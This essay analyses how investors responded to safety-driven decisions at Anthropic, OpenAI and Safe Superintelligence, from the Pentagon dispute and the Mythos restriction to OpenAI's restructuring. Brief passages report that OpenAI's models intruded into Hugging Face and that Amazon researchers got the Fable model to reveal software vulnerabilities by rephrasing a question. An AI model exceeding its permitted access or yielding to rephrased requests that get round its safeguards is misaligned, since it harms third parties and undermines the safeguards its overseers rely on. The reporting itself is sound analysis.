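Larger investors mostly worked for a settlement. Reuters reported in *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), citing seven people familiar with the talks, that investors had assured Anthropic's executives of their support while urging a solution. Lightspeed and ICONIQ, which had both praised Anthropic's safety work when they led its funding rounds, were in touch with the executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. They wanted above all to prevent a ban that would apply to every Pentagon contractor.

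Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Other investors thought he could no longer give in, because employees and consumers had come to support Anthropic for his stand.

Investors could press Anthropic to settle without asking it to drop its restrictions. OpenAI said that its own Pentagon agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so an investor could reasonably believe that a more tactful chief executive would have kept both the restrictions and the contract. Amodei disagreed and told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the settlement that investors wanted might have reduced safety in ways they did not see. He later apologized for the tone of that message, according to The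 Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, but he kept the two restrictions.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when its dispute with the Pentagon came up in a meeting with Hegseth (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). Other prominent backers also said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence, so their silence is poor evidence that they disapproved.

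Amazon also had its own reason for caution, because Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have barred military suppliers such as Amazon from selling Anthropic any computing power. But a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern about such designations, without naming Anthropic.

The most public support from the investment world came from organizations that invest partly for social goals. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several others joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They joined as friends of the court, who don't have to own shares in the company, so their brief is weak evidence of what Anthropic's shareholders wanted.

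None of this reporting describes an investor who withheld money because of the refusal. One of the six investors in Mathews's article had recently sold their stake to another investor, but the article gives no reason, and the large profit would be reason enough. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Amazon invested a further $5 billion in the May round and raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in its accounts for that quarter.

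Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions threatened investors' confidence, which could make capital more expensive and eventually leave Anthropic unable to train its next models. A major investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Yet in April several venture capital firms offered Anthropic money at a valuation of $800 billion or more, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse, which cites Bloomberg and TechCrunch. Anthropic turned them down and raised $65 billion in May.

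### Holding back Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. These organizations would use it for defensive cybersecurity under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also put what it called substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

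Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it gave up, and no outside estimate seems to exist, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose unrestricted sales of Mythos would have raised revenue by 10 percent until June 9, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. With run-rate revenue averaging about $40 billion over those nine weeks, the restriction would have cost

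0.10 × $40 billion × 9/52 ≈ $0.7 billion

That is less than 0.1 percent of the company's May valuation. Even a 50 percent increase in sales would have been worth only about $3.5 billion. Anthropic gave up less than this if it lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. It would have given up more if customers had moved permanently to a competitor, but analysts generally saw Anthropic as ahead at the time. A delay that let a rival take the lead would be a much harder test of investors' tolerance. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raises the possibility that analysts would decide the listed company was slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot.

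Holding Mythos back may even have worked as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to sell freely also advertises how capable it is. The government's conduct fits this reading. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. In May the administration was defending the supply-chain designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt the model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

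But a very capable model would have attracted the government under any release plan. Mythos also cannot explain Anthropic's earlier growth, since the company had announced run-rate revenue above $30 billion on April 6, the day before it unveiled Project Glasswing. It is plausible that the restriction worked as marketing in the weeks that followed, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the model. If it did work as marketing, investors had no loss to tolerate, because the restriction earned back what it cost.

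### The Fable shutdown

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, with additional safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more restricted related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the government lifted the order on June 30. At May's pace, the whole company was earning about $2.3 billion every 18 days, which is how long the order lasted. The two new models accounted for only part of that, so the direct loss was smaller. Anthropic did not choose this loss, and it argued against the order in Washington.

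Amazon reportedly set off the shutdown. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, recounts media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House, by some accounts after telling Anthropic. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as normal.

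If the reports are accurate, Amazon, a large shareholder, acted on a safety concern at some risk to its own investment. Its concern may have been sincere, but it also sells competing models, and two analysts interviewed by Roytburg suspected a commercial motive. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, said Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy, and Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group said a setback for the leader would do Amazon little harm. Amazon's interests as a shareholder, supplier and competitor conflict, so this episode cannot establish how much it values safety.

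Linthicum also thought that Anthropic was hurting its future valuation by fighting the government. He worried that regulators could switch off a product overnight, and said little about the sales Anthropic lost through its own caution. By September, some buyers of private shares were complaining about price. An investor at the firm Underline told Garfinkle (2026) that Anthropic felt overpriced and OpenAI underpriced.

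### From $380 billion to $965 billion

Growth can account for all of the $585 billion that Anthropic's valuation gained between the February and May rounds. At the May price of about 20.5 times run-rate revenue, the $33 billion of run-rate revenue added over those months was worth

20.5 × $33 billion ≈ $677 billion

Growth that fast could also hide a penalty from investors. If they had expected the Pentagon dispute to remove $3 billion of annual revenue, they would have lowered the valuation by about $62 billion at the same multiple, which is only 6 percent of the May price. A reward of similar size would be just as hard to detect.

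The offers that Anthropic turned down in April are more informative, because they came soon after the worst weeks of the dispute. An $800 billion valuation was about 27 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $30 billion at the time, almost exactly the multiple that investors had paid in February. If venture firms had seen Anthropic's refusal in the dispute as a serious mistake, they would probably have offered less per dollar of revenue. These were only offers, though, and they came after Lin had suspended the broad bans on March 26, when Anthropic had lost military business but kept most of its other customers. The bidders might have been much more worried if Hegseth's order to contractors had stayed in force.

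Professional analysis of the May price also focused on the business. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note published on the day Fable 5 launched, Rolfes (2026) lists five things investors still needed to learn before they could justify $965 billion. They concern gross margin, the sources of revenue, profitability, governance and the cost of computing power. The list does not include the military restrictions or the limited release of Mythos.

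The evidence best fits the view that investors tolerated Anthropic's decisions to give up sales. They kept investing, and their objections were mostly to Amodei's diplomacy, though a few disagreed with the refusal itself. There is no sign that they rewarded the decisions by paying extra. Some may have tolerated them partly because they had little leverage, since Anthropic could easily replace an unhappy investor.

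Both decisions restricted who could use a model and for what purpose, but neither took money or computing power away from building the next one. Rao told the court that investors finance Anthropic because they believe its models will stay at or near the frontier. Losing a military contract did not threaten that belief, and withholding Mythos probably strengthened it. Moving a large share of computing power from capability research to alignment research would risk Anthropic's place at the frontier, and the same investors could well object.

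## Investor pressure in OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling future models. Its investors had no formal way to object, because a nonprofit controlled the company and every investor had signed an agreement accepting that the nonprofit's mission came before their returns. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power, and within three years it had given investors much more ordinary terms.

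### Capped returns and the "spirit of a donation"

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any returns beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to shrink. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that they had reached single-digit multiples.

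The nonprofit's board had the final say over the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made it hard to prioritize safety.

The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company whose members included OpenAI employees, opens with a notice that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to. The agreement for OpenAI's main for-profit company advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. ProMarket cites an estimate that OpenAI still attracted more than $20 billion on these terms. According to The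 Fletcher School, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

So investors were willing to sign away their right to put profit first. That is some evidence that they tolerate spending on safety, but an investor who expects the board never to use its power gives up very little by signing.

A cap on returns can also change what investors want. Suppose a cautious plan returns 10 times an investor's money for certain, while a reckless plan has an even chance of returning 30 times or nothing. The reckless plan returns 15 times the money on average, so an investor without a cap would prefer it. A cap of 10 times reduces that average to 5, so the investor would prefer the cautious plan. But the cap has this effect only if success would bring returns above it. Someone who invested when OpenAI was worth $157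 billion, with a cap of 10 times, would not reach the cap until the company was worth about $1.6 trillion. For most of the money OpenAI has raised, the cap would have been too distant to have much influence on daily decisions.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Its shares fell 1.7 percent that day, a loss of nearly $50 billion in market value, several times what it had invested in OpenAI.

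Investors, including Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia, immediately began pushing for Altman's return. Investors drew up a list of possible new directors that reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. Some looked into suing the board, though the agreements they had signed would have made that difficult.

Thrive had a more practical means of pressure. It was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's removal put the deal in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him. They relied on sales that OpenAI arranged to turn their stakes into cash, because under the Aestas agreement members could not transfer their interests without the company's consent.

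The directors at first resisted the investors. On Saturday they agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but missed the deadline for doing so. On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. That night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, much as the 2019 plan had allowed, but Dario Amodei declined.

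On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who followed them. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, under a new board chaired by Taylor.

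### What the directors' later accounts add

The directors later described Altman's removal as a dispute mainly about honesty, although much of the early coverage had treated it as a revolt by people worried about safety. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

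Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, and had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A board needs reliable information about safety work in order to protect it.

But none of these accounts describes a dispute over the safety budget. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the removal. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

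Investors who wanted Altman back were therefore not choosing between him and a larger alignment team. Vinod Khosla came closest to attacking the directors' views on safety when he wrote during the crisis that their "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. His firm, Khosla Ventures, was among the first investors that OpenAI thanked in 2019 for being aligned with its mission. His criticism went beyond the clumsy dismissal to a belief that he thought had damaged the company, but it was not a demand to spend less on safety.

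### Investors or employees?

The order of events suggests that the employees' letter did most to reverse the decision. Investors had been lobbying since Friday, but the directors still appointed Shear on Sunday night. They gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to resign, which would have left the board with little to govern. Toner had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, so the loss of investors' money alone was unlikely to persuade her.

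Investors made OpenAI employees' threat to resign much more believable. Employees of a private company rarely resign together, because each would have to find a job and might lose unsold shares. Microsoft removed the first problem by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. It also had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could hope to carry on much the same work. Thrive's offer to buy employees' shares gave them more to lose by staying with a board that had put the sale at risk.

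Employees also had other reasons to support Altman. The board gave them almost no explanation, and many trusted him. Toner says that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, so the directors seem to have misjudged employees even more than investors.

Investors probably could not have reversed Altman's removal by themselves, and employees would probably have found it much harder without Microsoft. Investors also did not get everything they wanted. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had removed Altman, kept his seat, and Altman returned to the board only after WilmerHale had finished its review. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

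The crisis exposed a weakness in OpenAI's original design, which protected the board from shareholders' votes but not from the loss of staff, money and computing power. A future board that wanted to halt a profitable model for safety reasons would need to consider whether staff would leave and whether a strategic investor would hire them.

### The pledge of 20 percent

The evidence about money and computing power includes one broken promise, but it is too limited to show that OpenAI's safety work began to decline when the directors lost their seats, as is sometimes claimed.

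In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. No other frontier developer had publicly committed this much to long-term alignment research.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because the amount was fixed while OpenAI's computing power was growing fast. Suppose that computing power doubled every year. If OpenAI had one unit in the first year, it would have used 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over four years. A fifth of the original unit, supplied every year, comes to

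4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units, or about 5 percent of the total

OpenAI never clarified whether it meant even that. If the team was to receive the 20 percent once, spread over four years, its share would have been only 0.2 units, or a little over 1 percent.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing power had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

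Leike blamed the company's leaders and did not mention investors, and the people who spoke to Fortune did not attribute the refusals to investors either. But OpenAI was short of chips, and Leike's team needed the same ones as ChatGPT and the next models. Chips withheld from his team could serve paying customers or train a model to show to new investors, so it is reasonable to infer that the need for revenue and capital worked against him. OpenAI's leaders would have faced the same choice even with patient investors, because customers and competitors also put pressure on them to move quickly.

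OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. A small Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, lasted until February 2026. Specialist safety groups have been short-lived at OpenAI, but these closures don't show how total safety spending changed, since the company can reassign people without ending their work. The count of roughly 200 full-time safety workers at OpenAI in 2026 was the largest for any developer.

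In 2024 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit also set up a Safety and Security Committee, and Altman left the committee that September so that it could oversee the company independently. In October 2025 the nonprofit promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how much would go to each or set a deadline. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 is a different kind of expense. It guards against what current models might do, and does not show how much OpenAI invests in controlling later ones.

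No published document, testimony or news report shows an investor asking OpenAI to cut safety spending. Investors did press for Altman's return and a different board, and after the crisis they began asking OpenAI to change its corporate structure.

### Money that depended on a conversion

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by Thrive that included Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a more conventional company within two years. The Fletcher School explains that their investment would in that case become debt. If OpenAI did convert, they would receive shares with no cap on profits, and possibly seats on the board.

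A clause like this changes what happens if the company does nothing. Before October 2024, OpenAI's directors could keep the old structure at no cost. Afterwards, keeping it would leave the company owing $6.6 billion, when it reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion that year. The directors could still legally refuse to restructure, but they would have needed new lenders or investors to pay off the old ones.

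The threat was strongest if OpenAI did badly. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion before its own money. At that price, the October investors' stake was worth roughly

$6.6 billion × 260 / 157 ≈ $10.9 billion

An investor would not normally give up $10.9 billion of stock to recover $6.6 billion. The investors could still use the clause to bargain for better terms. It would also have protected them if OpenAI's value had collapsed, although OpenAI would then have been least able to repay.

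SoftBank's clause made some of OpenAI's new funding depend on its conversion. SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, including $10 billion from other investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion at first and the rest around the end of 2025, but the total would fall to as little as $20 billion if it had not converted by December 31. OpenAI was planning data centers on the assumption that it could keep raising money at this pace, so losing $20 billion would have forced it to find another backer or slow down.

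These are the clearest documented investor demands in OpenAI's history, and they concern what investors would own. No reported term required a smaller safety budget or a faster release. Investors presumably wanted the conversion because it could earn them more money, and a company whose owners have no cap on profits may treat safety differently. That effect is inferred from investors' incentives rather than shown by the clauses.

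Events in May 2025 support the narrower reading. OpenAI had planned to make its for-profit company independent of the nonprofit. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank did not withdraw, and Altman said the revised plan was enough for OpenAI to raise the money it needed. Investors were therefore prepared to leave control with a nonprofit as long as they received ordinary shares.

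The year-end deadline may also have helped the two attorneys general. With $20 billion depending on timely approval, OpenAI had good reason to accept conditions it might otherwise have fought.

### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later share sales have reduced the foundation's stake to 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to 23.3 percent.

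Microsoft also gained protection against the nonprofit's board. Under the old contract, TechRepublic notes, Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's technology would end if the board decided that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Under the new one, an independent panel of experts has to confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models last until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. For Microsoft, as a strategic investor, securing its future as a supplier was probably worth more than a seat on the board.

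In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained written promises about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms, among others:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take stockholders' financial interests into account.
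- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

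Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, imposed similar conditions, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

That rule is stricter than public benefit corporation law, which lets an investor argue that a precaution costs too much. An OpenAI director who gave that argument any weight in a safety decision would violate the company's charter.

The effect of these terms depends on which decisions count as safety issues. Whether to release a model that failed a test is clearly a safety issue. How to divide chips between alignment research and a new product might be one too, but directors could just as easily call it a budget decision and consider investors' interests. California's memorandum doesn't set a minimum for safety spending or reserve computing power for it. If the attorneys general had applied these terms in 2023, Kolter's committee could have stopped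 the release of a dangerous model, but Leike would still have had to ask OpenAI's leaders for chips.

The foundation can require the company to supply staff, research and technology free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's own board settles any disagreement. In principle, the foundation could use this power to run alignment research that the company did not want to pay for.

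The two boards are unlikely to disagree often, because they share most of their members. The memorandum requires only Kolter and one other foundation director to stay off the company's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on where their duties lie, which is rather weak protection against a conflict the structure creates.

### Did investors gain at the mission's expense?

Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others, objected that directors of the new company would have no duty to favor the nonprofit's mission over investors. The old company, it pointed out in a follow-up to its first open letter, had a contractual duty to put that mission ahead of profit. The October conditions answer this objection for safety and security, provided the attorneys general enforce them, but not for other matters, including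 how OpenAI shares the wealth it expects to create.

The critics also objected to the loss of the cap. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually produced $5 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but would receive $1.3 trillion with its 26 percent of the shares. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $260 billion with its shares. The two arrangements pay it the same amount at a total of about $1.35 trillion. The $1 trillion limit is only an assumption, but for any limit there is a break-even total below which the nonprofit does better with shares and above which it does worse. The nonprofit also holds a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years,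 which would recover some of the difference.

The earliest investors probably gained a good deal from the end of the old rules, which would have capped their returns at 100 times their investment. If one of them had bought in at a $3 billion valuation in 2019, and later share issues had halved the stake, the investment would have been worth about 142 times its cost at the $852 billion valuation of June 2026.

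In December 2024, OpenAI replied that its mission required the money because developing AGI would take more capital than it had imagined. It argued that investors contributing such large sums needed conventional shares, and that the change would leave the nonprofit with far more resources.

The fundraising record gives this argument some support. OpenAI raised an estimated $20 billion under the capped structure. Investors had put in more than $180 billion by September 2026, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Most of the difference came after OpenAI had promised to convert or had converted. But OpenAI's sales also grew enormously in those years, and investors might have offered much more under the old terms too, especially since the cap would not have limited a new investor's returns until the company was worth trillions.

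OpenAI also assumes that its mission requires it to compete at the frontier. Someone who thinks safe AI requires slower development would see an extra $160 billion as part of the problem. Neither side has shown that the new structure changed how much OpenAI spends on safety, because the company has never published its safety spending for the years before or after the change.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had abandoned the nonprofit's purpose for profit. He later sought up to $134 billion. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman leave its board.

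On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) confirms that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's investors enriched themselves unlawfully at the charity's expense. No ruling on an appeal has been reported.

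The trial also revealed little about investors and safety. Rogers excluded the question of whether AI threatens human survival. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. Musk was also not a typical disappointed donor, since he owns a competitor, xAI, and in 2018 had proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it into his car company, Tesla.

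The verdict mattered most to OpenAI's shareholders because it removed a threat to the new structure as the company prepared to go public.

### A listing filed in June and put off in September

Three weeks later, on June 8, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's accounts before investors see them. OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). The company was then worth about $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

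OpenAI had not chosen a date for its stock market listing. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* quotes a statement in which the company said that a listing might take a while because some of its plans, which it did not specify, would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

Within weeks there were reports that the listing would slip to 2027 for financial reasons. Outlook Money's *OpenAI IPO* mentions Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation, volatile technology shares, and how shares in Musk's SpaceX had traded since their debut.

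In September, Altman gave a different reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were moving recklessly. Altman told Fortune that, given everything happening in safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out 2026. He wanted to work on safety and alignment, and on cooperation between companies and governments, and said he was happy to do so as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

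Altman's explanation implies that he expected public shareholders to make this work more difficult, and he may well believe that. A listed company must report results every quarter, and a halt in training would affect its share price within minutes. But the earlier reports of a delay make it unlikely that safety was the only reason. OpenAI also had legal trouble that summer over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, which it would have had to describe in detail in a prospectus. Garfinkle wondered whether Altman finds it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns, and noted that the investors' payday now looked far off.

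Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure over the timing, and there are no reports of investors publicly demanding an earlier date. Their patience is limited evidence that they support safety work, because investors who expect a higher price in 2027 would accept the delay whatever they thought of alignment research, and those who wanted to leave could try to sell privately. The listing was still on hold in late November, when NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) appeared. Postponing it does OpenAI little harm as long as private investors keep supplying capital. The company's two-week halt in training that summer is better evidence that its current owners will tolerate a precaution that hurts the company, because it lost time against its competitors.

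## Safe Superintelligence and xAI: money for opposite approaches to safety

Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with no plans to sell anything for years. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, sells a chatbot, Grok, that has some modes with fewer safety filters than usual. Both companies have raised billions of dollars, partly from the same investors, but comparing their valuations may not show what investors think of safety.

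### What Sutskever's investors agreed to

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. SSI says its only product is a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever said at the founding that SSI would build nothing else first. According to GZERO Media, he meant safety as in nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety."

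Investors who accepted this gave up early sales, but their money funds both safety work and an attempt to build the most powerful AI in the world. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it has never published how it divides its budget.

SSI has a regular for-profit structure, according to CTech's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $1B at $5B valuation for safe AI startup*, so no special legal form protects the promise. Even in 2024, Gross, SSI's fundraiser, was describing a fairly short wait for a product. He said the company wanted investors who supported its mission, and in particular its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research before bringing a product to market.

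### From $5 billion to $32 billion without a product

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. The round valued the company, which had 10 employees, at $5 billion. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) attributes the size of the round to the founders' pedigree.

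By February 2025, SSI was in talks to raise money at a much higher valuation. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's reputation and the new research approach he said his team was pursuing. Fortune (2025) soon reported that the investment firm Greenoaks planned to invest $500 million at a valuation above $30 billion. SSI ultimately raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, and Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz also took part, according to a news item on OODA Loop.

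SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months. Its safety promise was the same in both rounds, so the September price should already have included any premium for it. Investors may have come to value the promise more, but more likely they had seen encouraging research or were responding to the rising price of famous researchers.

An investor with no interest in safety could also have justified the price. If SSI had a 2 percent chance of becoming worth $1.6 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value was

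0.02 × $1.6 trillion = $32 billion

before any allowance for the wait. The calculation needs a belief in Sutskever's ability to make a breakthrough, and no view at all about alignment.

SSI's investors have said little. Sequoia Capital repeats SSI's slogan on its website but gives no reason of its own for investing. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has said more. It first invested in 2025 and invested much more in July 2026. Seetharaman, citing a person briefed on the deal, puts the second investment at $5 billion. NVIDIA (2026) said it made the deal after getting rare access to SSI's research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones on Nvidia's computers. The announcement describes SSI's goal as "robustly aligned" AI, but Huang does not mention safety in his statement.

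Nvidia also had chips to sell. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that SSI was mainly using Google's chips in 2025. Google's parent, Alphabet, had invested in SSI the same week it announced a deal to supply them. The 2026 agreement gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest systems and is supposed to increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. Both chipmakers would therefore have had a reason to invest even if SSI had been working on something else.

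Nobody has disclosed the price of the July deal. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) still gives the valuation as $32 billion. The total SSI has raised is also uncertain. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it was $3 billion, while PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's new money, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). SSI may have quietly raised $4 billion in the intervening eight months, or PitchBook may count something that Sutskever left out.

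### Sutskever's second thoughts about releasing products

In that November interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still liked being out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally, because people cannot prepare for something they find so hard to imagine. He also thought superintelligence might take a long time. He forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, while a typical venture fund has to return its investors' money in about ten.

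When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself. SSI then received $5 billion, which few chief executives could raise after giving that answer. Sutskever had also turned down Meta's offer to buy the company while he was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. Gross left for Meta, but there are no reports of investors trying to force a sale, even though one could have given the earliest investors a large, quick profit. They tolerated the refusal, perhaps because they expected to earn more by waiting.

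By August 2026, according to an estimate reported in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. If that is right, it is one of the few known cases of investors pushing a developer to abandon a costly restraint it had adopted partly for safety. But the article doesn't name an investor who made such a demand, and nine months earlier Sutskever had given his own reasons for releasing sooner.

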